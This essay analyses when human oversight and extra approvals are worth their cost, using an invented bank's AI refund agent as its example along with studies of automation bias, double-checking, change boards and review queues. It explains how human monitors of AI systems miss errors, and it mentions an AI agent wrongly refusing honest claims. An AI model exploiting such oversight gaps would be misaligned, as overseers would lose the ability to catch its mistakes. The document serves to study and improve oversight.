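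A survey of 89 Italian neonatal units complicates the case for reserving double-checks for the most dangerous drugs. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked everything, according to *Medical error in neonatal units*. Units that did no double-checks showed no significant difference from those that double-checked everything. The survey can't establish cause and effect, because units with many errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, and units that look harder for errors will also report more.

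### Four eyes and bribery

Organisations often use the "four-eyes principle", another name for dual control, against corruption, on the theory that a briber would need to win over two people. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this in a game in which participants could offer and accept bribes at the expense of others. Officials decided either alone or in pairs who could exchange messages. Corruption was higher when pairs decided. In their messages, talk of profit crowded out concern for the people who would lose.

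The participants played for small sums and didn't risk their jobs, so the experiment can't be used to predict what a bank's employees would do. It also tested honesty, not the ability to spot mistakes. But it shows that a second person can be an accomplice as well as a witness, particularly when the two talk before deciding.

Changing which reviewers are paired may help. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004) reports a related experiment in which bribers and officials were matched at random in each round, and the level of bribes fell by almost half compared with fixed pairs. If the bank worries that reviewers approve refunds for friends, its software could choose the second reviewer at random and hide her name until both have decided.

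### More guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States put more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. An added guard might be working with the terrorists and could defeat the whole force from inside. Guards might also shirk because they expect others to do the job. The organisation might feel so well protected that it takes bigger risks.

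To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that every additional guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the outcome is very different if each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85.

| Guards | Each guard, Sagan's assumption | Whole force | Each guard, Bunn's alternative | Whole force |
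|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the guard force works best with two guards and is useless with six. Under Bunn's alternative, it improves up to about five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn finds his version more plausible because many facilities have large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think individual effort falls to zero after a handful of guards. He also notes that no public data exist on how strong shirking is, so nobody can determine the right number of guards from either curve.

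Bunn adds that people can be braver in larger groups. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and he thinks they would be more likely to fight if the force were larger. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects that a large refund is fraudulent might hesitate to block it alone but do so if a colleague agrees.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation and found support for two of his three mechanisms. Extra guards backfired when a single fault could defeat the whole system, and shirking wasted effort and made that problem worse. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent but not how often it occurs. Bunn's suggestion is more useful in practice. He proposed using the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already stage to measure how performance changes with the size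 of the guard force. The bank could do the same by planting faults in queues with one reviewer and in queues with two.

### Experiments on people overseeing AI

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias erodes people's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Several later experiments measured how well individuals resist bad advice from AI systems.

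In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job applicants. When the AI's recommendations were severely biased towards one race, participants' choices followed the bias about 90% of the time.

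Expertise offers some protection but not enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors trained in using AI six written cases, each with a language model's suggestion. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored about 73%, and the others about 85%. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, only 13.6% of testers rejected the command.

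These participants worked alone. Far fewer experiments seem to have studied groups, and their results are mixed. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang et al., 2023) compared individuals and groups who used an AI model to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the model more, whether it was right or wrong. They were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation, and by one measure their decisions were fairer. Discussion therefore seems to have increased confidence more than scepticism. A second reviewer who talks to the first before deciding could have the same effect.

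The largest relevant trial is of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software scored each scan for risk, and the clinics assigned one radiologist to most scans and two to those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see what the software had marked. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and required 44% fewer readings. In results published in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI-supported group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the standard group.

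A second radiologist was therefore not essential for most of these scans. But the trial didn't compare one person with two under otherwise equal conditions, because the software served as an extra reader with different strengths and weaknesses. Researchers could also wait to see which women developed cancer and so learn what the readers had missed, which the bank can't do with its refunds.

### Green's case against oversight policies

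In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. Studies find that people follow bad algorithmic advice, override good advice, and sometimes add biases of their own.

Green then argues that oversight which doesn't work can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. A government agency can defend a controversial algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The bank's governance committee may have accepted the agent partly because "a person approves every refund above £200", although the reviewers catch only about a third of the agent's mistakes. Adding a second signature would make this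 safeguard sound stronger even if it stopped no more bad refunds.

He therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using it is appropriate at all, and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public should then be able to review and approve that case democratically.

One reply is that oversight works under some conditions and fails under others. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers need enough power to change the outcome, enough information about the system and the situation, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, and that people can introduce errors as well as remove them. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely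 and less severe. They also distinguish levels of ambition, from taking over when the AI fails, to detecting its errors, to the most demanding aim, which is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone. Green's criticism is justified when a policy promises that most demanding level but provides staff only to take over when the AI fails.

Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI*, agrees that overseers are fallible but thinks institutions can allow for this, much as democracies do with officials. He suggests measures such as limiting overseers' terms, having them decide collectively and subjecting them to outside scrutiny. Research on groups gives some reason to doubt that collective decisions will help much unless members first judge the case separately.

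A more modest defence is that weak oversight can still be worth having. The bank's reviewers reject about 40 of the 4,000 recommendations a month, and if those rejections are right, customers and the bank are better off. Green's argument applies only if the bank uses the agent more freely because the reviewers are there. Sagan feared the same kind of false confidence at nuclear sites. The bank could check for this by asking the committee whether it would have approved the agent had it known that reviewers miss two-thirds of the mistakes. If not, the committee accepted an unsuitable system because the reviewers were there.

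Green's remedy has limits too, because a public body that approves a system in advance can also misjudge it and may review it only once. But his demand for evidence is reasonable and fairly easy to meet. Before the bank tells anyone that two people check each refund, it can plant some faults and count how many the second person catches.

### What makes a second review worth having

The most valuable difference between two reviewers is in the evidence they see. Take the case in which 20% of faults are invisible in the agent's summary and the first reviewer catches 70% of all faults. A second reviewer who is equally good but works from the same summary raises the total to 79%. Now suppose that the second reviewer reads the courier's own records and the customer's original message, so that every fault is visible to her, but that she catches only half of them. Together they catch

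0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.125 × 0.5) = 0.85

or 85%. The weaker reviewer adds 15 percentage points and the stronger one only about 9, because the weaker one can find faults that the first reviewer had no chance of seeing.

She also needs to reach her own answer before she learns anyone else's. The payment software could show her only the claim at first, then reveal the agent's recommendation and Reviewer 12's decision after she has recorded her judgment. The EU's two-person rule for face matches doesn't specify whether the second person must judge before seeing other answers. Separating the two judgments is easier at a bank than on a hospital ward, where the second nurse may be standing next to the first.

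A blind first judgment has drawbacks. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists interpret X-rays with the help of AI. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. People seem to become attached to an answer once they have written it down. If the two reviewers disagree, the bank should therefore send the claim to a third person rather than have the two settle it themselves.

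Different expertise helps when a fault is visible but hard to recognise, as with the 14 medication errors that nurses checked and missed in the simulated emergencies. A second nurse with the same training may well make the same mistake, while a pharmacist might know at once that the dose was too high. Only one of the 89 Italian neonatal units had a pharmacist do the double-check, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. At the bank, a fraud specialist would recognise a doctored receipt that two disputes handlers had accepted. She might overlook a bereaved customer's complaint, so she should be responsible only for checking for fraud.

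Reviewers also need to find out what they missed. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of images with many targets, and feedback on each answer, helped people catch more of the rare targets later. A reviewer at the bank may have the same problem, since only about one in 33 recommendations she sees is faulty. An hour at the start of each week with many seeded faults, followed by the right answers, might keep her in practice.

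Each reviewer needs separate feedback. If the bank reports only that the pair stopped a bad refund, the reviewer who missed it learns nothing and may even feel more secure. The bank could privately tell each reviewer which faults she missed but her colleague caught, and which they both missed. Catching faults that both repeatedly miss probably requires different evidence or a different kind of expert, because a third reviewer of the same kind would most likely miss them too.

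## What approvals cost in time, and when they are worth it

A second reviewer with different evidence may catch faults that the first missed, but every valid refund then has to wait for her too. Requiring another signature on releases also makes the invented bank's customers wait for useful improvements, and a known fault keeps doing harm until somebody approves the fix.

### Where the delay arises

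Suppose a new version of the refund agent needs reviews from security, compliance and validation, and each review takes five working days on average. If each starts when the previous one ends, the reviews delay the release by 15 working days on average.

If all three start on the same day, the release waits for the slowest. That would be five days if every review took exactly five, but some reviews take a day and others take three weeks. Suppose the durations are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are fairly short and a few are very long. The first of the three then finishes after 5/3 days on average, the second takes another 5/2 days, and the last takes another 5:

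5/3 + 5/2 + 5 = 9.2 days

A fourth reviewer would add five days to sequential review but only 1.25 days to parallel review. Parallel review saves less when one function is always slow. If compliance averages ten days and the other two functions average 2.5 each, sequential review still takes 15 days, but parallel review takes about 10.9.

These figures apply only if every reviewer approves the first version they see. If each reviewer sends back one version in five, and a returned version starts again with the first reviewer, the average rises from 15 days to about 24, not counting the time spent making corrections.

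Most of a "five-day review" is probably time in a queue. Suppose the compliance team can clear ten cases a week. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random, review times are exponential and the team takes one case at a time. The average time from submission to decision, in weeks, is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With eight arrivals a week, the time to a decision is 1 / (10 − 8), or half a week. Raising arrivals to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples that time to two weeks. Each case still takes half a day of work, so a proposal spends nine and a half of its ten working days waiting.

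The wait for compliance approval is short because the team is idle a fifth of the time, though a manager may see that slack as room for more approvals. If the bank asked the same team for a second signature on each of its eight weekly cases, the team would have 16 reviews to do and time for ten, so the backlog would grow by six a week. In practice, the staff would probably start skimming, and each of the two signatures on a case would involve less checking than the single one does now.

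### Approval boards in software

Software companies have argued for years about who should approve changes to systems that customers are using. Some send important changes to a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote them. Others rely on review by a colleague in the same team and on automated tests.

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals. In its *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. But two of the four measures used to define the performance groups are how often a team releases changes and how long a change takes to reach users. A slow approval process will therefore push a team towards the bottom group even if it makes the software safer.

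The share of changes that fail is a fairer test of safety, and DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. The survey also supported one explanation of how approvals could backfire, which is that teams needing more approvals release larger batches less often, and larger batches are riskier. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, had reported a similar result from the same research programme. According to the passage quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, outside approval was associated with lower speed and was not correlated with the failure rate.

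These are survey answers collected at one moment, so they can't show what would happen if a company abolished its board. Respondents were recruited through mailing lists, social media and each other's contacts, which probably favoured people who already liked the methods under study. The bigger problem is that companies often add approvals after a run of failures, as DORA points out. A board could be preventing many failures at a troubled company whose failure rate still looks no better than average. The 2019 report also confusingly summarises earlier research as finding that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Taken literally, that would mean heavy approval went with fewer failures, the opposite of what the surrounding text argues.

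The research programme's later findings don't resolve this. Its current advice, DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, still rests on the 2019 data. Its 2025 research focused on AI and drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and over 100 hours of qualitative data (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the main result: AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. This is a reason to check AI-written code carefully, but it doesn't show whether an outside board should do the checking.

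The FCA's *Implementing technology change* draws on records of over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Review boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected nothing all year. Still, 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

These figures don't prove that the boards were useless. Firms send their riskiest changes to the board, so a higher incident rate is to be expected, and staff may drop a bad proposal because they know the board will see it. Emergency changes, which go through a shortened process, caused new incidents only 1.5% of the time. This is weak evidence against long approvals because, as the FCA notes, staff may not open a new incident while the old one is still open.

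The firms' records support only part of the case against heavy approval. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems, but so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year. The firms that relied most on DevOps, the approach the Google researchers favour, had a slightly higher failure rate, though the FCA drew no firm conclusion from this with 23 firms in the main sample. A survey described in Forrester's *The New Change Management* also supports only part of that case. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures, but effective change management correlated strongly with availability.

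A board probably shouldn't review every change. DORA recommends that a colleague approve each one, which still keeps duties separate, and that teams flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. It also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

This advice works for only some of the refund agent's faults. When a change takes down a website, somebody notices within minutes and the change counts as a failure. But when a change makes the agent refuse honest claims from people who phone, the website stays up and no incident appears in the statistics. A second engineer is well placed to catch the first kind of fault but not the second. The software evidence is therefore a weak argument against asking compliance about a new model, though a fairly good one against asking a committee about every code change.

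### One study, 43 ethics committees

Medical research provides an unusually clear example of many approvers deciding the same question. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006) describes how Green and colleagues sought approval for one observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where each site's research ethics committee had to decide separately.

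One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a shortened review, 31 required a full one, and the remaining site rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but most of the changes they wanted were to the wording of the consent form. Only 12% of sites asked for substantive or procedural changes.

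Wording can matter to a patient deciding whether to take part, and the committee that rejected the study may have had a point. But all the committees had much the same documents, so the time went on repeating a check, and the fortieth committee was unlikely to find a danger that the previous 39 had missed. Since January 2020, US federal rules have required most federally funded studies that involve several institutions to use a single review board.

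Hospital AI committees could easily fall into the same pattern. If a group of 12 hospitals buys one tool for head scans, 12 committees might each spend months reading the supplier's validation report. If one committee read it for all of them, each hospital would then check only what differs locally, such as its scanners, its patients and who responds to an alert at night.

### When AI multiplies the work to be reviewed

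The length of a reviewer's queue depends on how much work arrives as well as how much the reviewer can handle, and AI can increase the amount arriving very quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The data covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

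By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The queue model predicts very long waits at that load unless something else changes.

At this company, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. Over the same period, automated AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, and towards the end the company began approving some changes automatically.

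He and colleagues measured the 90th percentile of waiting times, which the slowest tenth of changes exceeded. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that received a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company therefore recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through careful review, while careful reviews remained slower than before. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

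In the study, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean the missing reviews had never caught much, but both measures count only faults that somebody found and dealt with fairly soon. He and colleagues caution that they miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers only one enthusiastic company with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose for themselves when to start using the tools. It is good evidence that human review can become the bottleneck, but much weaker evidence that a company can do without it.

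### What financial firms report

Banks describe a similar bottleneck before deployment. At the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025, participants thought that caution in second-line risk functions "may delay AI deployment pipelines", but disagreed about whether it was excessive. They also mentioned the shortage of AI skills and the wish to show supervisors comprehensive evidence of compliance. Data protection assessments slowed some projects, as did contract negotiations with AI suppliers unfamiliar with the needs of regulated firms.

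Nobody at the roundtables measured the delay, and the participants came from firms with an interest in lighter requirements. Their list of causes is still useful, because different causes need different remedies. A bank that waits six weeks for a supplier's contract won't go live any sooner by removing a compliance signature. Firm size may also matter. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a consortium of firms and regulators thought that larger firms may face higher internal barriers to adopting AI, and that smaller firms might struggle to develop governance quickly enough.

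Reviewing costs money after deployment too. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) reports that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable costs, those that grow with each task, of an AI agent doing customer service in banking. Payments for the language model's use account for another 20 to 25%. The oversight figure is widely repeated as a share of all running costs, but it leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. If fixed and variable costs were equal, oversight would be 35 to 38% of the total.

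McKinsey presents this as its own analysis and doesn't explain how it arrived at the numbers. Even if they are right, a high share doesn't mean that a bank is overspending on oversight. If the price of the language model halves and reviewers work the same hours, oversight becomes a larger share of a smaller bill. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, two to four human teams oversee the agents, and the full cost per customer still falls from $50–150 to $10–30.

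### How delay affects safety

The best argument for accepting delay is that some mistakes do enormous damage within minutes. In August 2012, a technician at the US trading firm Knight Capital failed to copy new software onto one of eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, although someone could have compared the servers in a few minutes. When the market opened, the server began sending large numbers of unintended orders, and within about 45 minutes the firm had taken on positions that cost it more than $460 million.

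Waiting can also be useful. If the bank installs its supplier's new model two weeks after other customers do, one of them may discover the problem with phone claims first. The delay makes the installation safer only if some customers don't wait and the bank asks them or the supplier what happened.

Delay does most harm when the proposed change is a fix. If the correction to the April release had needed ten working days of approvals, another 600 customers would have been wrongly refused, at about 60 a day, and lost a total of £42,000. The bank should be able to restore the old version at once under its emergency rules. A correction that consists of new code is harder to speed up because it could contain a new fault, but the reviewers can at least review it first.

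Slow approval also encourages engineers to save up changes. Suppose each change to the agent has a 3% chance of containing a serious fault. If every release takes weeks to approve, engineers may put six changes into one release, which then has about a 17% chance of containing at least one fault. The total number of faults is the same, but if the error rate jumps after the release, nobody knows which change caused it, and going back to the old version also removes the five good changes.

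When approvals are slow, staff may also stop asking for them. A disputes handler who has waited four months for the bank to approve a tool that summarises complaints can paste a complaint into a public chatbot on her own phone. A customer's account of his divorce is then on another company's servers, and the bank's approval statistics don't show it. A quick answer such as "no, because it stores customer data abroad, but you can use this one" protects the customer better than a thorough answer months later.

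### A test for an extra approval

Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He accepts that some checkpoints may be necessary for accountability even if they rarely change anything. For the others, the bank can compare what an extra approval prevents with the time it takes.

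Let p be the chance that a proposal still contains a serious fault after the existing checks, and c the share of those faults that the extra approver would catch. If a fault does harm H, the approval prevents p × c × H of harm on average.

On the other side is D, the cost of the delay and of the approver's time. The approver will also refuse some good proposals. If she refuses a share r of them, and a good proposal is worth V, this costs (1 − p) × r × V on average. The extra approval is worth having if

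p × c × H > D + (1 − p) × r × V

The catch rate c must count only faults that would otherwise get through. If an approver finds 70% of all faults, but her colleagues would have found all of those without her, her c is zero.

The table applies the test to two changes to the refund agent. The bank already has its normal reviews for each change and is considering adding another approver, whose queue is ten working days. All the values are invented.

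| | New wording for the agent's letters | Limit raised from £200 to £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a remaining serious fault (p) | 2% | 5% |
| Share of those faults the approver catches (c) | 50% | 40% |
| Harm from a fault (H) | £2,000 | £400,000 |
| Harm prevented on average | £20 | £8,000 |
| Approver's time | £50 | £200 |
| Ten days' delay | £400, at £40 a day | £1,500, at £150 a day |
| Good proposals refused, at r = 5% | £123 | £449 |
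| Total cost | £573 | £2,149 |

For the letters, the harm is the cost of answering confused customers and sending corrections. The daily benefit is fewer phone calls, because the wording is clearer. For the higher limit, the harm is an extra £80,000 a day of fraud with forged receipts, for an assumed five days until the bank notices. The daily benefit is the reviewers' time saved. In both cases, V is three months of the daily benefit.

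The extra approval for the letters costs far more than the harm it prevents. A fault would have to do more than £57,000 of harm to justify it. Even without the queue, the approver's hour alone would cost more than the harm she prevents.

For the higher limit, the approval is well worth its cost, and it would still be worth it if the chance of a remaining fault were 2% instead of 5%. But this depends on the approver catching faults that earlier reviewers missed. The table assumes a fraud specialist who spends half a day attacking the proposal with forged receipts. If the bank instead asks another manager to read the same report as everybody else, and he catches only 5% of the remaining faults, he prevents £1,000 of harm. That is less than the £1,500 cost of the delay, even before counting his time.

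Better monitoring also reduces the value of approval. If the bank could detect the fraud and lower the limit within one day, a fault would cost £80,000 and the specialist would prevent only £1,600 of harm on average, less than her approval costs. The bank might do better to spend the money on detecting repeated receipts. The strongest argument for the software researchers' approach is that an organisation that can find and undo a mistake quickly has less need to prevent it beforehand.

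### Where the sum can mislead

The bank has to measure harm by what it costs the customer. If it used only its own accounts, the 900 wrong refusals in April would count as a gain. The person proposing the change also shouldn't supply all the numbers. The operations manager knows what a day's delay costs her department but will probably give a high estimate, and compliance may do the same for the harm.

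Some of the inputs are fairly easy to find. The bank can estimate p from the share of similar releases that later caused incidents, and c by planting faults in proposals and counting how many the extra approver finds after the others have finished. It can calculate the delay from the timestamps in its approval records. DORA suggests measuring how long changes wait for outside approval and how that varies with their risk.

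The test is least reliable for rare disasters. Suppose one more review of a frontier model would cost a laboratory $100 million in delay and would catch a tenth of the remaining faults that could lead to a loss of $200 billion. Leaving aside any good releases it would refuse, the review is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above one in 200. It would therefore be worthwhile at a chance of one in 100 but not at one in 1,000, and anybody would find it hard to tell those two apart for a new model. Most of the loss would also fall on people outside the laboratory, who have no say in the estimate. For such cases, a limit set in advance, like the bank's maximum of 20 wrong decisions, is a better guide.

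### Approvals that delay other approvals

The test treats each proposal separately, but proposals share a queue. The letter waiting for a pointless signature delays the proposals behind it, including those that need careful review.

Suppose three of the 9.5 cases that reach the compliance team each week are changes as minor as the letters. If a team leader approves those instead, 6.5 cases remain, and the average time to a decision falls from ten working days to about one and a half. The bank could get part of that benefit by hiring. If the team could handle 11 cases a week instead of ten, with all 9.5 still arriving, the average would be a little over three working days.

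The shorter queue changes the result for the £1,000 limit as well. With a wait of one and a half days, the delay costs about £215 instead of £1,500, and the extra approval costs about £860 in total. The approval is then worth having even if the bank can detect the fraud within a day.
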